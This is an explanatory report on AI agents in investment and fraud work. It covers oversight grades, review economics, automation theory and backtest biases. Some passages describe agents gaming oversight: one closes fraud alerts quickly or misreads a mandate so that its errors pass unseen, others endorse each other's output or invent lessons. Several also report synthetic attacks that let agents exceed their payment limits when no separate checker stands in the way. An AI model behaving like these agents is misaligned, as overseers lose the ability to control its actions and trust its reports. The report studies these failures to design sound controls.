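# AI Agents in Investment and Fraud Decisions: Effects on Managers and Human Oversight

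## Who makes investment and fraud decisions, and what is being automated

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for example to order shares or hold a payment. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Banks, fund managers and private investors have begun to let agents choose what to buy and sell and decide which payments and accounts look fraudulent, work that analysts and managers used to do. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), financial firms already use agents for fraud detection.

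Advocates of AI agents claim that the agents improve the performance of managers responsible for investment and fraud decisions, and that fewer people need to take part in those decisions. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might raise returns only because a manager checks its proposals, or it might let a bank halve its fraud team without changing its fraud losses.

CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses a paper by Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, who argue that people's limited capacity to make decisions is the central constraint on institutional asset management. By the time a committee has met and approved a purchase, the opportunity may have gone. Auditoria's *Finance AI 2026* goes further, proposing that firms set policies in advance and let agents work within them without human approval at each step. But Auditoria sells such software, and its example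 is invoice approval, where somebody can usually look up the right answer, which isn't possible when deciding whether a share is worth buying.

### One investment, from mandate to review

Suppose a pension fund gives an asset manager £500 million to invest in European shares. The fund's trustees set the mandate: what the manager may hold, how much risk it may take, and which index they will compare the results with. An analyst studies companies and writes a case for buying shares in a maker of industrial pumps. The portfolio manager decides whether the case is convincing and, if so, how much to buy, say 2% of the fund, or £10 million.

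A risk manager checks the proposed order against the limits, finds that the fund already has a lot invested in heavy industry, and cuts the order to £7.5 million. A trader sends the order to the market, normally through an algorithm that splits it into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price. Operations staff check what the fund received against what the manager ordered. Some months later, the portfolio manager and an investment committee review whether the case for the pump maker proved right, and the trustees look at the whole fund's return. The portfolio manager answers for the result and the risk manager for the limits. In a small firm one person may do several of these jobs, and a private investor does all of them.

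Adding an agent to this chain creates a difficulty at the risk check. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, point out that a language model's output is probabilistic, while permission to move money must be definite at the moment of action. They propose a separate program, which the agent cannot bypass, to check each proposed action against the mandate, the limits and any required approvals. They tested a prototype with 36 synthetic attacks, including oversized amounts, swapped recipients and expired mandates. All 36 got through when the agent had direct access to execution, 20 got through when ordinary checks were built into the software that ran the agent, and none got through the separate checker. All three versions allowed the eight legitimate requests. The test used no live language model, and the results follow largely from how each version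 was built, so they confirm that the mechanism works as intended but don't estimate how often a real agent would break its limits. Even with the checker in place, Gong and colleagues keep a named person responsible for the mandate and its consequences.

### One payment, from score to report

Suppose a bank customer sends £2,000 at eleven at night, from a new phone, to someone she has never paid before. A scoring model compares the payment with her history and with past frauds and estimates the probability of fraud, say 0.7. The model only produces this number, and a rule turns it into an action. The rule releases the payment below 0.5, blocks it above 0.9, and in between holds it and raises an alert for a fraud analyst, who phones the customer and then releases or cancels the payment. The head of fraud operations is responsible for the thresholds, which in practice depend on costs and staffing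 as well as on the model.

Banks use a separate, slower procedure to investigate whether the account at either end of a payment belongs to a criminal. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, divides this work into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, completing and filing it, and continuing to monitor the account. Banks must send these reports to the authorities when they suspect money laundering or fraud. Alerts can come from employees and police inquiries as well as from software.

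Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* describes a typical division of labour. A first-level analyst spends five to ten minutes on an alert and either clears it or passes it to a senior analyst, who may spend two to eight hours on the transaction history, the client's profile and the other parties. If the activity still looks suspicious, a reporting officer decides whether to file a report and is personally liable for the decision. Sanction Scanner sells compliance software and its timings are rough, but they indicate how analysts' time is divided.

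Analyst labour also limits what the bank detects. A head of fraud operations with too few analysts can raise the alert thresholds until the team can handle the volume. FFIEC tells examiners to verify that the bank has enough staff to review its alerts, and says the bank should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to the staff it has. An agent that could investigate cases would ease this limit. But its mistakes might be hard to find, because a wrongly closed alert may leave little trace. US law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a report, according to the accounting firm KPMG's summary of an official clarification.

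### Rules, scores, algorithms and agents

Much of this automation is old. Banks have used computers to score card payments for fraud since the 1990s, and trading firms have long used algorithms to execute orders. Software can now also attempt to read company filings, form a view, assemble a case file and write the conclusion.

This report distinguishes four kinds of software. A fixed rule takes the same action whenever its condition is met, such as holding any first payment above £5,000 to a new recipient. A scoring model, trained on past data, returns a number. A trading algorithm carries out an instruction within set parameters, such as buying 100,000 shares by the close of trading without exceeding a tenth of the day's volume. Some trading algorithms also pick the trades, following a strategy that people specified and tested beforehand. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps.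 *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines a genuine agent as one that determines for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. It also says that firms apply the term too loosely, using it for older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy.

A system's sophistication does not determine how much authority it has. A decision is autonomous if it takes effect without a person approving that particular case. A simple rule that refuses a payment at three in the morning therefore makes an autonomous decision, while an agent that only writes research notes does not. In the payment example, every payment that scored below 0.5 or above 0.9 went through or was stopped without human review, and no agent was involved.

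Ang, Azimbayev and Kim describe a design that would automate far more of the investment chain. About fifty specialised agents estimate the returns of asset classes, build portfolios, criticise one another's work and vote. One agent proposes new ways to build portfolios, and another compares past forecasts with actual results and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. The agents would take over the work of the analyst, the portfolio manager and most of the committee, within limits set by the client's written investment policy and with a human overseer. According to the CFA Institute article, this overseer probably cannot be passive yet. If one agent misreads the policy, the error can reach all the others before they vote, and agents that share an underlying model tend to endorse each other's output. The article adds that in volatile markets, when clients most need them to work,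 such systems have done worse.

### Four grades of authority

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) sorts agents by how much they are allowed to do: assist, recommend, act with approval, or act autonomously. Its examples include trading and anti-money-laundering work. The same levels also apply to decisions about held payments.

| Grade | Investment | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Gathers market data and company filings for the analyst | Gathers the customer's past payments and device history for the fraud analyst |
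| Recommend | Proposes buying £10 million of a share and gives reasons | Proposes cancelling the held payment and gives reasons |
| Act with approval | Prepares the order and submits it once the portfolio manager agrees | Prepares the cancellation and carries it out once the fraud analyst agrees |
| Act alone | Buys, sells and resizes positions within its limits | Cancels or releases the payment and closes the case |

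The FCA uses five levels, named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The most important distinction is between approver and observer. Up to the approver level, there is a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person approves it. At the observer level, there is a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop or reverse its actions.

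Regulators use the second term more loosely. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, applies it to any arrangement in which a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence (*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). A rule that passes some cases to a person and lets the system decide the rest is called deferral, and the middle band of scores in the payment example is a simple case. The FSB also describes a human in command, who sets how much autonomy a system has but does not monitor individual decisions.

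A single firm can mix these arrangements. The FSB draft, published for consultation in June 2026, suggested that one or two people approve agent transactions above a certain value. The final guidance is firmer. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also drops a line from the draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans.

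An observer "on the loop" has almost no power when nobody can undo the action. A bank that holds a legitimate payment can release it an hour later. But if it releases an instant transfer to a thief, it may never recover the money, and a fund that buys the wrong share can only sell it at whatever price the market then offers.

Automated decisions are also harder to review later. Han reports a credit experiment in which a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original refusal. If an agent only summarises the file, a human underwriter can still explain the decision, but if the agent refuses the loan itself, the firm has only the records it kept to explain why.

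### What would count as better performance

"Managerial performance" has at least four meanings in this field. It can mean that managers make better decisions, earning higher returns for the risk taken or stopping more fraud for each honest customer inconvenienced. It can also mean that they make decisions faster or at lower cost, that each manager handles more decisions, or that managers report that the tool has helped.

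Speed and decision quality can move in opposite directions. If a tool cuts the first look at an alert from ten minutes to two, an analyst can close five times as many, but if its summaries leave out incriminating details, more fraud gets through. Claims about performance often rest on speed and volume because they are easy to count. Checking whether decisions have improved requires a baseline, and the new tool may not beat it. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In tests it did not do so consistently, its training data proved unrepresentative of the data it would handle in use, and the bank kept the old model.

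For fraud, the comparison has to count two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate transaction that the system treats as fraud; a false negative is a fraud that it treats as legitimate. How many of each a bank gets depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Take an invented bank with a million payments, of which 1,000 are frauds, a base rate of 0.1%. Its model marks 90% of the frauds and only 1% of the legitimate payments:

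- 900 frauds caught and 100 missed (the false negatives)
- 9,990 legitimate payments marked (the false positives)
- 10,890 alerts in all, of which about one in twelve is a fraud

If the base rate were 1%, the same model would produce 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half its alerts would be right. A team can therefore look much better or worse at its job because the amount of crime has changed. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. At the original base rate, the model classifies 99.0% of the million payments correctly, but a system that never marked anything would score 99.9%. A first look at the model's 10,890 alerts, at five to ten minutes each, would take about 900 to 1,800 hours, nearly all of it spent on honest customers.

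For investment, the corresponding measure is excess return, which is the return above a stated benchmark, adjusted for risk in some studies. If a fund returns 12% in a year when its index returns 10% and cash earns 2%, its simple excess return is 2 percentage points. But if the fund holds riskier shares that tend to move 1.3 times as much as the index, an investor could have had the same exposure by borrowing to buy more of the index, for a return of 2% + 1.3 × (10% − 2%) = 12.4%. The fund's risk-adjusted excess return is therefore −0.4 percentage points.

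## What theory says about handing decisions to machines

Having a person check a machine's decisions is worthwhile only if the mistakes she catches would have cost more than her time and the mistakes she makes herself. A short calculation shows when this is true for a suspicious payment.

Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. If the bank allows it and it is a fraud, the bank loses £1,000. If the bank blocks it and it is honest, the trouble with the customer costs £50. The bank can also pay £8 for an analyst to review the payment, but she misses 20% of frauds and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate payments. With these invented figures, the expected costs are:

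- allow: 1,000p
- block: 50(1 − p)
- review: 8 + 0.2 × 1,000p + 0.05 × 50(1 − p) = 10.5 + 197.5p

The bank should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states this rule for decisions with unequal error costs in general. Without an analyst, the bank should block whenever p exceeds 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. With an analyst, review is the cheapest option when p is between about 1.3% and 16.0%. If the analyst misses half the frauds instead of a fifth, the expected cost of review rises to 10.5 + 497.5p and that range narrows to about 2.1% to 7.2%.

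| Probability of fraud | Allow | Block | Review, 20% of frauds missed | Review, 50% of frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £10.00 | £49.50 | £12.48 | £15.48 |
| 5% | £50.00 | £47.50 | £20.38 | £35.38 |
| 10% | £100.00 | £45.00 | £30.25 | £60.25 |
| 20% | £200.00 | £40.00 | £50.00 | £110.00 |

The invented bank in the previous section had 10,890 alerts, of which 900 (8.3%) were frauds. At these costs, blocking every alert would cost it £499,500, all of it from blocking honest customers. Sending every alert to the better analysts would cost about £292,000. Sending them to analysts who miss half the frauds would cost about £562,000, so the bank would do better to block every alert than to use those analysts.

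An analyst who never made a mistake would be worth £8 for any p between 0.8% and 84%, while one who missed more than about 78% of frauds would not be worth £8 at any p. The value of a human check therefore depends heavily on its quality, and a rule that only requires a person to look at each case does not set a standard for that quality.

### Which cases should go to a person

The calculation also provides the best argument for needing fewer people. A better scoring model gives more payments a probability close to zero or one, so fewer fall inside the review band and the bank can decide more payments automatically, at lower cost. This works only if the probabilities are right and the analyst is good at the particular cases that remain.

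*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats deferral as a case-by-case choice between the machine and the expert, based on whose errors have the lower expected cost. A payment that leaves the machine unsure may leave the analyst just as unsure, in which case her review doesn't improve the decision. A payment on which the machine is fairly confident may still be worth sending to her if she knows something about that kind of customer that isn't in the data.

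An analyst's time is also limited. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) examines a common arrangement in which one model screens applications for fraud and passes on only as many alerts as the human experts can handle. In the payment example, a shortage of analysts effectively raises the cost of each review. If reviewing one payment means giving up other work worth £20, the band for the better analyst narrows to 2.8–11.1%.

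Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate a break-even price for a review, the most a firm should be willing to pay, by dividing the error costs that deferral saves by the share of cases deferred. Their formula assumes the reviewer is always right, so the price is too high for a fallible one. In the payment example, at the 4.8% threshold where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost, a review is worth up to £47.60 from an infallible reviewer, £35.70 from the better analyst and £21.40 from the worse one.

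Singh and colleagues also show that a deferral rule can fail on rare events. They tested conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The machine decides if the set contains exactly one label; otherwise a person does. The guarantee can hold across all cases but fail for the rare class, which has too few cases to affect the average much. Overall accuracy misleads for the same reason. The tests covered 15 datasets, including one of 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent. In the worst results, the sets contained the true label for less than 1% of rare-class cases. Setting the guarantee separately for each class raised this coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. Singh and colleagues assumed a range of error rates for the human reviewer, so their cost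 savings still depend on how well real reviewers perform.

Investment fits this framework less well. A portfolio manager reviewing an agent's proposal can also accept it, reject it or pay for more research, but she seldom has a reliable estimate of p. A loss doesn't prove that approving the purchase was a mistake, so a fund may need years of results to learn whether its reviewer misses 20% of bad ideas or 50%. By then it may have replaced the reviewer and the agent.

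### The right to decide and the reason to look

The analyst's miss rate, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends in practice on how hard she looks. Economists have a theory of when someone with the power to overrule a decision will make the effort to check it.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate, who may prefer different projects, each try to find out which of several projects is good. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, since on average it beats doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority even though the superior keeps formal authority.

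Let e be the probability that the subordinate knows the facts, and α the share of the superior's best profit B that she gets on average from his favourite project. She chooses E, her own probability of knowing the facts, so that

(1 − αe)B = the cost of a little more effort.

The left side is what she gains by looking. It shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or better aligned with her, so she looks less.

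The subordinate could be an AI agent whose proposals match the superior's interests in 80% of cases. The other 20% might come from an agent that has learned to close alerts quickly, or one that has misread a mandate. If B is 100 and the superior's effort costs 50E², her best E is 1 − 0.8e. When the agent knows the facts 60% of the time, she investigates enough to know them 52% of the time. If the agent's figure rises to 95%, hers drops to 24%. Her expected payoff, after the cost of effort, rises from 61.5 to 78.9, but the proportion of decisions in which she unknowingly approves something that suits the agent and not her also rises, from 5.8% to 14.4%.

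Both numbers matter for the claim that agents improve managerial performance. The manager is better off with the more capable agent, and checking less is the right response to what she knows. But she also exercises less control, though her job description hasn't changed. A bank that measured only her results would see the improvement and could easily miss the loss of control.

Several of Aghion and Tirole's other results apply directly to oversight of machines. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each and approves more of their proposals without examining them. A superior with less time does the same, because each hour of investigation delays the project and reduces its profit. Aghion and Tirole also analyse "contingent delegation", which is close to having a human on the loop. The subordinate acts without approval, and the superior can stop the project afterwards at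 a cost. She will then intervene only when the damage exceeds that cost. If unwinding a bad position costs a fund £40,000, a sensible manager leaves alone any mistake she expects to cost less.

One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for delegating probably does not apply to software. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to find good projects, so giving him the decision makes him work harder. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should therefore overload its managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager cannot meddle. Software does not search less thoroughly when a manager rejects its proposals. Without that effect, their model offers no case for overload, and a bank that puts one person in charge of a hundred agents has to justify it by the salaries saved.

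When a machine can make decisions, the problem becomes how to motivate the human. Suppose an employer can give a decision to either an AI or an employee. The AI's choices may match the employer's interests better, but the employee learns about the options only if she makes an effort, and she has little reason to do so if the AI will usually decide. The employer may therefore do best to leave the decision to her, but only if she can learn something the AI doesn't know. Otherwise, the employer loses nothing if she makes no effort.

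Research by Bastani and Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, suggests that paying people to check an AI's decisions becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Suppose an analyst earns a bonus whenever the final decision is right, and a careful check catches every error but takes effort she values at £2. If the AI errs once in 20 cases, she can approve everything and still earn the bonus 95% of the time. Checking raises her chance of earning it by only 5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £40 per case to make checking worth her effort. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus must be at least £2,000.

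The bank could instead pay the analyst for each error she finds, which is much cheaper in this simple example, but it must then be able to tell when she has found one. The argument also leaves out analysts who check carefully out of professional pride or fear of prosecution. Experiments are needed to measure how often real people accept a machine's mistakes, and later sections cover that evidence.

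### Losing the skill to take over

Motivation would not be enough if the person no longer knew how to do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about process plants and aircraft flight decks. Designers automate what they can because they think the operator is unreliable, and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

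Bainbridge argues that skills decay without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching must therefore take over with rusty skills and little context when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs to be more skilled than average at this point.

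Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for a person to judge a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

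Parts of this theory apply to finance better than others. Fraud analysts today work through queues of alerts rather than watching a quiet dial, and Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The danger comes when an agent clears the ordinary alerts and leaves only the strange ones, so that the analyst rarely sees what an ordinary customer looks like. A portfolio manager who supervises an agent-run fund is worse off. She may have to take over hundreds of positions during a market fall without having formed a view on any of them. A bank can hold a doubtful payment while someone decides what to do, much as Bainbridge recommends that plants shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap. A fund has no equally safe state, because selling everything is itself a large and possibly ruinous investment decision.

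Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The computer can decide at a speed and by methods that a person can follow, even where other methods would be more efficient. A bank might consider planting false decisions to keep its analysts alert, but Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if designers deliberately make it fail more often. She suggests that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. If she is right, a bank should subtract the cost of keeping its remaining staff competent from the salaries it saves through automation.

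### Managers as handlers of exceptions

Bainbridge's operator deals with whatever the machine cannot, and economists have long described managers in a similar way. In Garicano's (2000) model, workers attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable colleague. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to this model and derive its effects on the people at the top, whom they call solvers. In this report, the solvers correspond to managers.

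Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve alone. Each question from a worker takes up a fraction h of a manager's time, whether or not the manager knows the answer. A manager can therefore supervise n = 1/[h(1 − z)] workers of knowledge z. If h is one half, she can supervise four workers who solve half their problems, or twenty who solve 90%. More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so the best managers end up with the best workers and the largest teams.

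Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the work themselves or answer workers' questions, while non-autonomous agents can only answer questions. The effects on managers also depend on whether an autonomous agent knows as much as a worker did before AI ("basic") or as much as a manager did ("advanced").

| AI | Number of human managers | Span of control | Managers' pay |
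|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | Rises | Wider for those whose workers knew less than the AI, narrower for those whose workers knew more | Rises for the most knowledgeable |
| Autonomous, advanced | Falls | Wider for all who remain managers | Rises for the most knowledgeable, falls for those at the AI's level |
| Assists only | Falls if workers use the AI | Tends to widen | For the most knowledgeable, lower than with autonomous AI; may rise or fall compared with no AI |

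Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which increases demand for people who can handle the problems the AI can't solve. The number of managers rises as the best workers move up into management. Advanced AI makes expertise cheap as well, and the least knowledgeable managers move down into routine work.

The number of workers a manager supervises is a poor guide to her pay. Under the values Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly through the population and h equals one half. Before AI, the most knowledgeable manager supervises about 8.5 people, each of whom produces 1 and is paid 0.81, so she earns about 1.58. With basic AI of knowledge 0.425, she supervises only 3.5 agents, but each costs just 0.425 to rent, so her pay rises by about a quarter, to 2. With advanced AI of knowledge 0.85, she supervises 13.3 agents and again earns 2, while the pay of a manager who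 knows exactly as much as the AI falls from about 1.00 to 0.85.

In this model, if the AI can only assist, the least knowledgeable workers gain most because they get help without having to compete with the AI for work. They also used to ask the most questions, so once they ask the AI instead, the firm needs fewer human managers, and those who remain tend to supervise more capable people. Compared with autonomous AI, keeping agents to an advisory role reduces pay inequality but also lowers total output, because some computing power that could have done useful work sits idle.

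These results depend on particular assumptions:

- Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there is still more work than people and machines together can do. The first part makes human attention the bottleneck. The second rules out unemployment; without it, everyone less knowledgeable than an autonomous AI loses their job.
- Helping is cheap enough for managers to have large teams, and the AI cannot solve everything. If helping is costly, the most knowledgeable people can lose, and they certainly lose if the AI knows as much as they do.
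- Every firm uses the same AI, and firms have at most two layers. The second restriction matters most for assistance, since a worker can ask for help only once and may prefer a human expert to an AI that knows little more than she does.

The predicted span of control depends on a model's assumptions. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), firms choose how much their workers should know. As the automation of workers' tasks improves, the best span of control generally first narrows and then widens. If the cost of help is low and automation is good enough, the management layer disappears. So economic theory gives no general reason to expect fewer managers, and only job data can show which case applies.

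Ide and Talamàs take people's knowledge as given, an omission that matters for banks and funds because managers usually learned their trade by doing the routine work. In the model, basic AI increases the demand for experienced people while removing the jobs in which they would get that experience. Ide and Talamàs cite Beane and Anthony (2024), who found that junior analysts in investment banks were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the juniors. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983 about automated plants, where former manual operators were still relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

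The model also assumes that a worker, human or machine, detects every problem it cannot solve and passes it up rather than confidently giving a wrong answer. In fraud work, the costly failures often look like successes because the agent clears the payment, closes the case and raises no exception. A manager who reviews only exceptions will never see these failures. To find them, the manager must again pay £8 to check each case, even though most were decided correctly.

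## Investment agents in backtests and simulated markets

How closely a manager should check an investment agent depends on how good its decisions are. Most evidence about the quality of those decisions comes from backtests, in which researchers run a strategy on past market data to calculate what it would have earned. A backtest can cover decades of trading in an afternoon without risking money. But the researchers already know how the market moved during the period, and the agent's training data often includes that information too.

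### From the morning's news to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and describes a cycle that trading agents built on language models typically follow. Suppose such an agent runs a portfolio that includes the pump maker from the earlier example, and the company publishes its annual results at 7 a.m.

The agent first collects the announcement, news stories, the recent share price and sometimes an image of a price chart. Software converts these into a form the language model can use and records the time of each item. The times matter because news arrives irregularly while prices move constantly. An agent that pairs a two-hour-old story with the current price may act on news the price already reflects.

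A language model has no record of yesterday's trades unless the surrounding software stores one and adds it to the model's input. Xia and colleagues propose keeping the facts of the account (cash, holdings, open orders and limits) in a store that the model can read but not change, because a model that gets its holdings wrong could try to sell shares it does not own. They would keep the model's own notes on past trades separately, and the software would search them for episodes that resemble today's, such as earlier mornings when an industrial company beat forecasts.

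The model then produces a proposal. In a simple design, one model writes out an argument and chooses an action. Other designs instruct several copies of a model to play different roles in an investment firm. In TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, analysts examine different kinds of data, researchers debate the analysts' findings, a trader proposes a position and a risk team comments on it. Either approach produces a set of possible orders, ideally with a confidence score and a check against the account's limits. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) ran TradingAgents five times in its fastest configuration and measured a median of more than four minutes per decision. That delay hardly matters to a fund that trades once a month, but it is far too long in a sudden market fall.

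Software turns the agent's proposal into an order with a size and a time. A backtest sends no real orders, so the researchers must assume the price at which each order would have been filled. If the agent bases its decision on the closing price and the backtest lets it buy at that same price, the agent has traded on information that arrived too late to use.

Finally, the agent records the outcome of the trade and may write a lesson for next time. Xia and colleagues warn that these lessons can contain details that never appeared in the trading log, and recommend linking each one to the original record. Some newer systems also rewrite their own strategies.

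In this cycle the risk manager is usually a language model with its own instructions. The risk manager in the pension fund example cut an order because she had to enforce a limit and was personally responsible for it. An artificial risk manager that runs on the same model as the trader may make the same mistakes. The CFA Institute article raised this concern about agents that vote on one another's work.

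### An AI analyst and 3,300 mutual funds

The most striking claim that a machine can beat professional fund managers comes from deHaan, Lee, Liu and Noh, at Stanford and Boston College. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes how their "AI analyst" readjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2020. The analyst was a random forest, not a language model. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts shares by a series of simple tests. The analyst therefore belongs with the scoring models, and fixed rules turned its scores into trades.

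The team first trained the model on data from 1980 to 1990, relating 170 variables to later share performance. The variables ranged from interest rates and credit ratings to the tone of companies' earnings calls, and all came from public sources. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the team retrained the model every year on all the data up to that point. Each quarter, the procedure for a fund was as follows:

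1. Sort the available shares into ten groups by expected performance.
2. Where possible, replace holdings in the weak groups with similar shares from better ones, keeping the fund's risk level and number of holdings roughly as they were.
3. Sell any particularly bad holdings and put the money in an index fund.
4. Record the return for the quarter, put the portfolio back to what the human manager actually held, and start again.

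The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million per fund per quarter, and the adjustments added $17.1 million to that. Over the lifetime of each fund, the adjusted portfolio beat 93% of the managers. The adjustments altered about half of the holdings every quarter, though DeHaan described them as tweaks around the edges.

The size of this gain is hard to judge in dollars. McKenna (2025) reports in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%* that the average fund charged $3.6 million a quarter in fees. If fees were 1% of assets a year, the average fund held about $1.44 billion, and the gain was about 1.2% a quarter, or 4.8% a year, which few human managers come close to sustaining.

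Trading costs may account for part of the gain. *Mutual Fund Trading Costs* (Busse, Chordia and colleagues, 2017) puts the average for active US share funds at 0.75% a year, with higher costs for funds that trade more. If selling one share and buying another costs 0.5% of the amount moved, replacing half the portfolio every quarter would cost 1% a year, and replacing all of it 2%. At those rates, more than half of the gain would remain even if the $17.1 million was calculated before trading costs. Costs could be higher in practice, though. The model relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, so some of its gains may have come from small, thinly traded shares. Busse and colleagues found that large trades in small companies cost more, and a billion-dollar fund can push up the price of such a share by buying it.

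The result looks less like an even contest because the machine had three advantages over the managers. It used the random forest method from the start of the test, although Leo Breiman did not publish the standard form until 2001, eleven years in. It also had modern computing power throughout and no rivals using the same tool. Noh told Walsh that much of the benefit would disappear if every investor used the tool, because their buying would move the prices that the model exploits.

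The researchers also designed the model after the period had ended. Retraining it only on earlier data kept out future prices, but their choice of method and variables could still reflect thirty years of published research on what predicts returns. This is probably a minor problem, since investors in 1990 already knew a company's size and how much its shares traded.

The machine performed just as well when the team let it build portfolios with few constraints, so it did not need the managers' stock-picking. McKenna reports that it then put an average of 42% of the money in index funds. Because an index fund earns roughly zero above its benchmark, moving money into one improves the excess return only if the shares it replaces would have done worse, and the machine was apparently good at finding such shares.

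DeHaan himself calls the study a thought experiment about the returns managers missed because extra analysts and technology were too expensive. Read that way, it is good evidence that professional managers made poor use of public information, and it supports the claim that a scoring model could have improved their results if no one else had it. It does not test whether having a manager review each swap would have made the model's results better or worse.

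Other researchers have looked for AI's influence on real funds. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on public information and measured how closely US share funds' trades matched its signals. But a fund can match the signals without using machine learning, so one that matches them and does well may simply have good analysts. Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021) summarises older evidence that funds that advertised their use of AI beat human-managed peers but not the market.

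### What a language model remembers about the test

Look-ahead bias is the use in a backtest of information that was not available at the time. A random forest learns only from the data its developers choose, so the Stanford team could prevent this bias by controlling the dates of that data. Preventing it is much harder with a language model, which has already been trained on a large part of the internet.

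Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and a language model trained on text up to 2025 has many accounts of the failure in its training data. If researchers backtest the model on February 2023, it may sell the bank's shares and explain the sale with a plausible analysis of the bank's bond losses. Nobody can tell from the explanation whether the model inferred the risk from the information available that month or recalled the failure from its training data. An instruction to ignore later events does not remove information about them from the model. A human manager in February 2023 could not have known about the failure, so comparing the two would be unfair even if both had the same documents.

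Xia and colleagues describe several other ways for the future to leak in:

- Companies revise their accounts, and a database may hold only the corrected version.
- A news archive may record when a story was published and not when a trading system could have received it.
- A centred moving average, a common way to smooth prices, uses the days after a date as well as the days before it.
- The agent's own memory can leak. If a stored note says that a trade failed because of news released the next day, the software must not retrieve it until the backtest reaches that day.

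One remedy is to test a model only on dates after its training data ends. Another is to hide company names and dates, so that the model has to rely on the figures alone. Xia and colleagues cite work by Jeon and Lee (2026) that tests "blindfolded" models in this way. However, a model may still recognise a famous company from its accounts, and hiding names also prevents it from using some legitimate knowledge that any analyst would have had. Testing on later dates avoids these problems, but leaves only a few months of data for a new model.

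### Short tests, missing costs and lucky winners

A few months is far too short to show whether an agent can beat its index. Suppose an agent's average lead over its index is 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Over three months, its expected lead is 1.25 points, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent with no skill would lead by at least that much about 40% of the time. The expected lead would take about 16 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for statistical significance, and the model would be obsolete by then.

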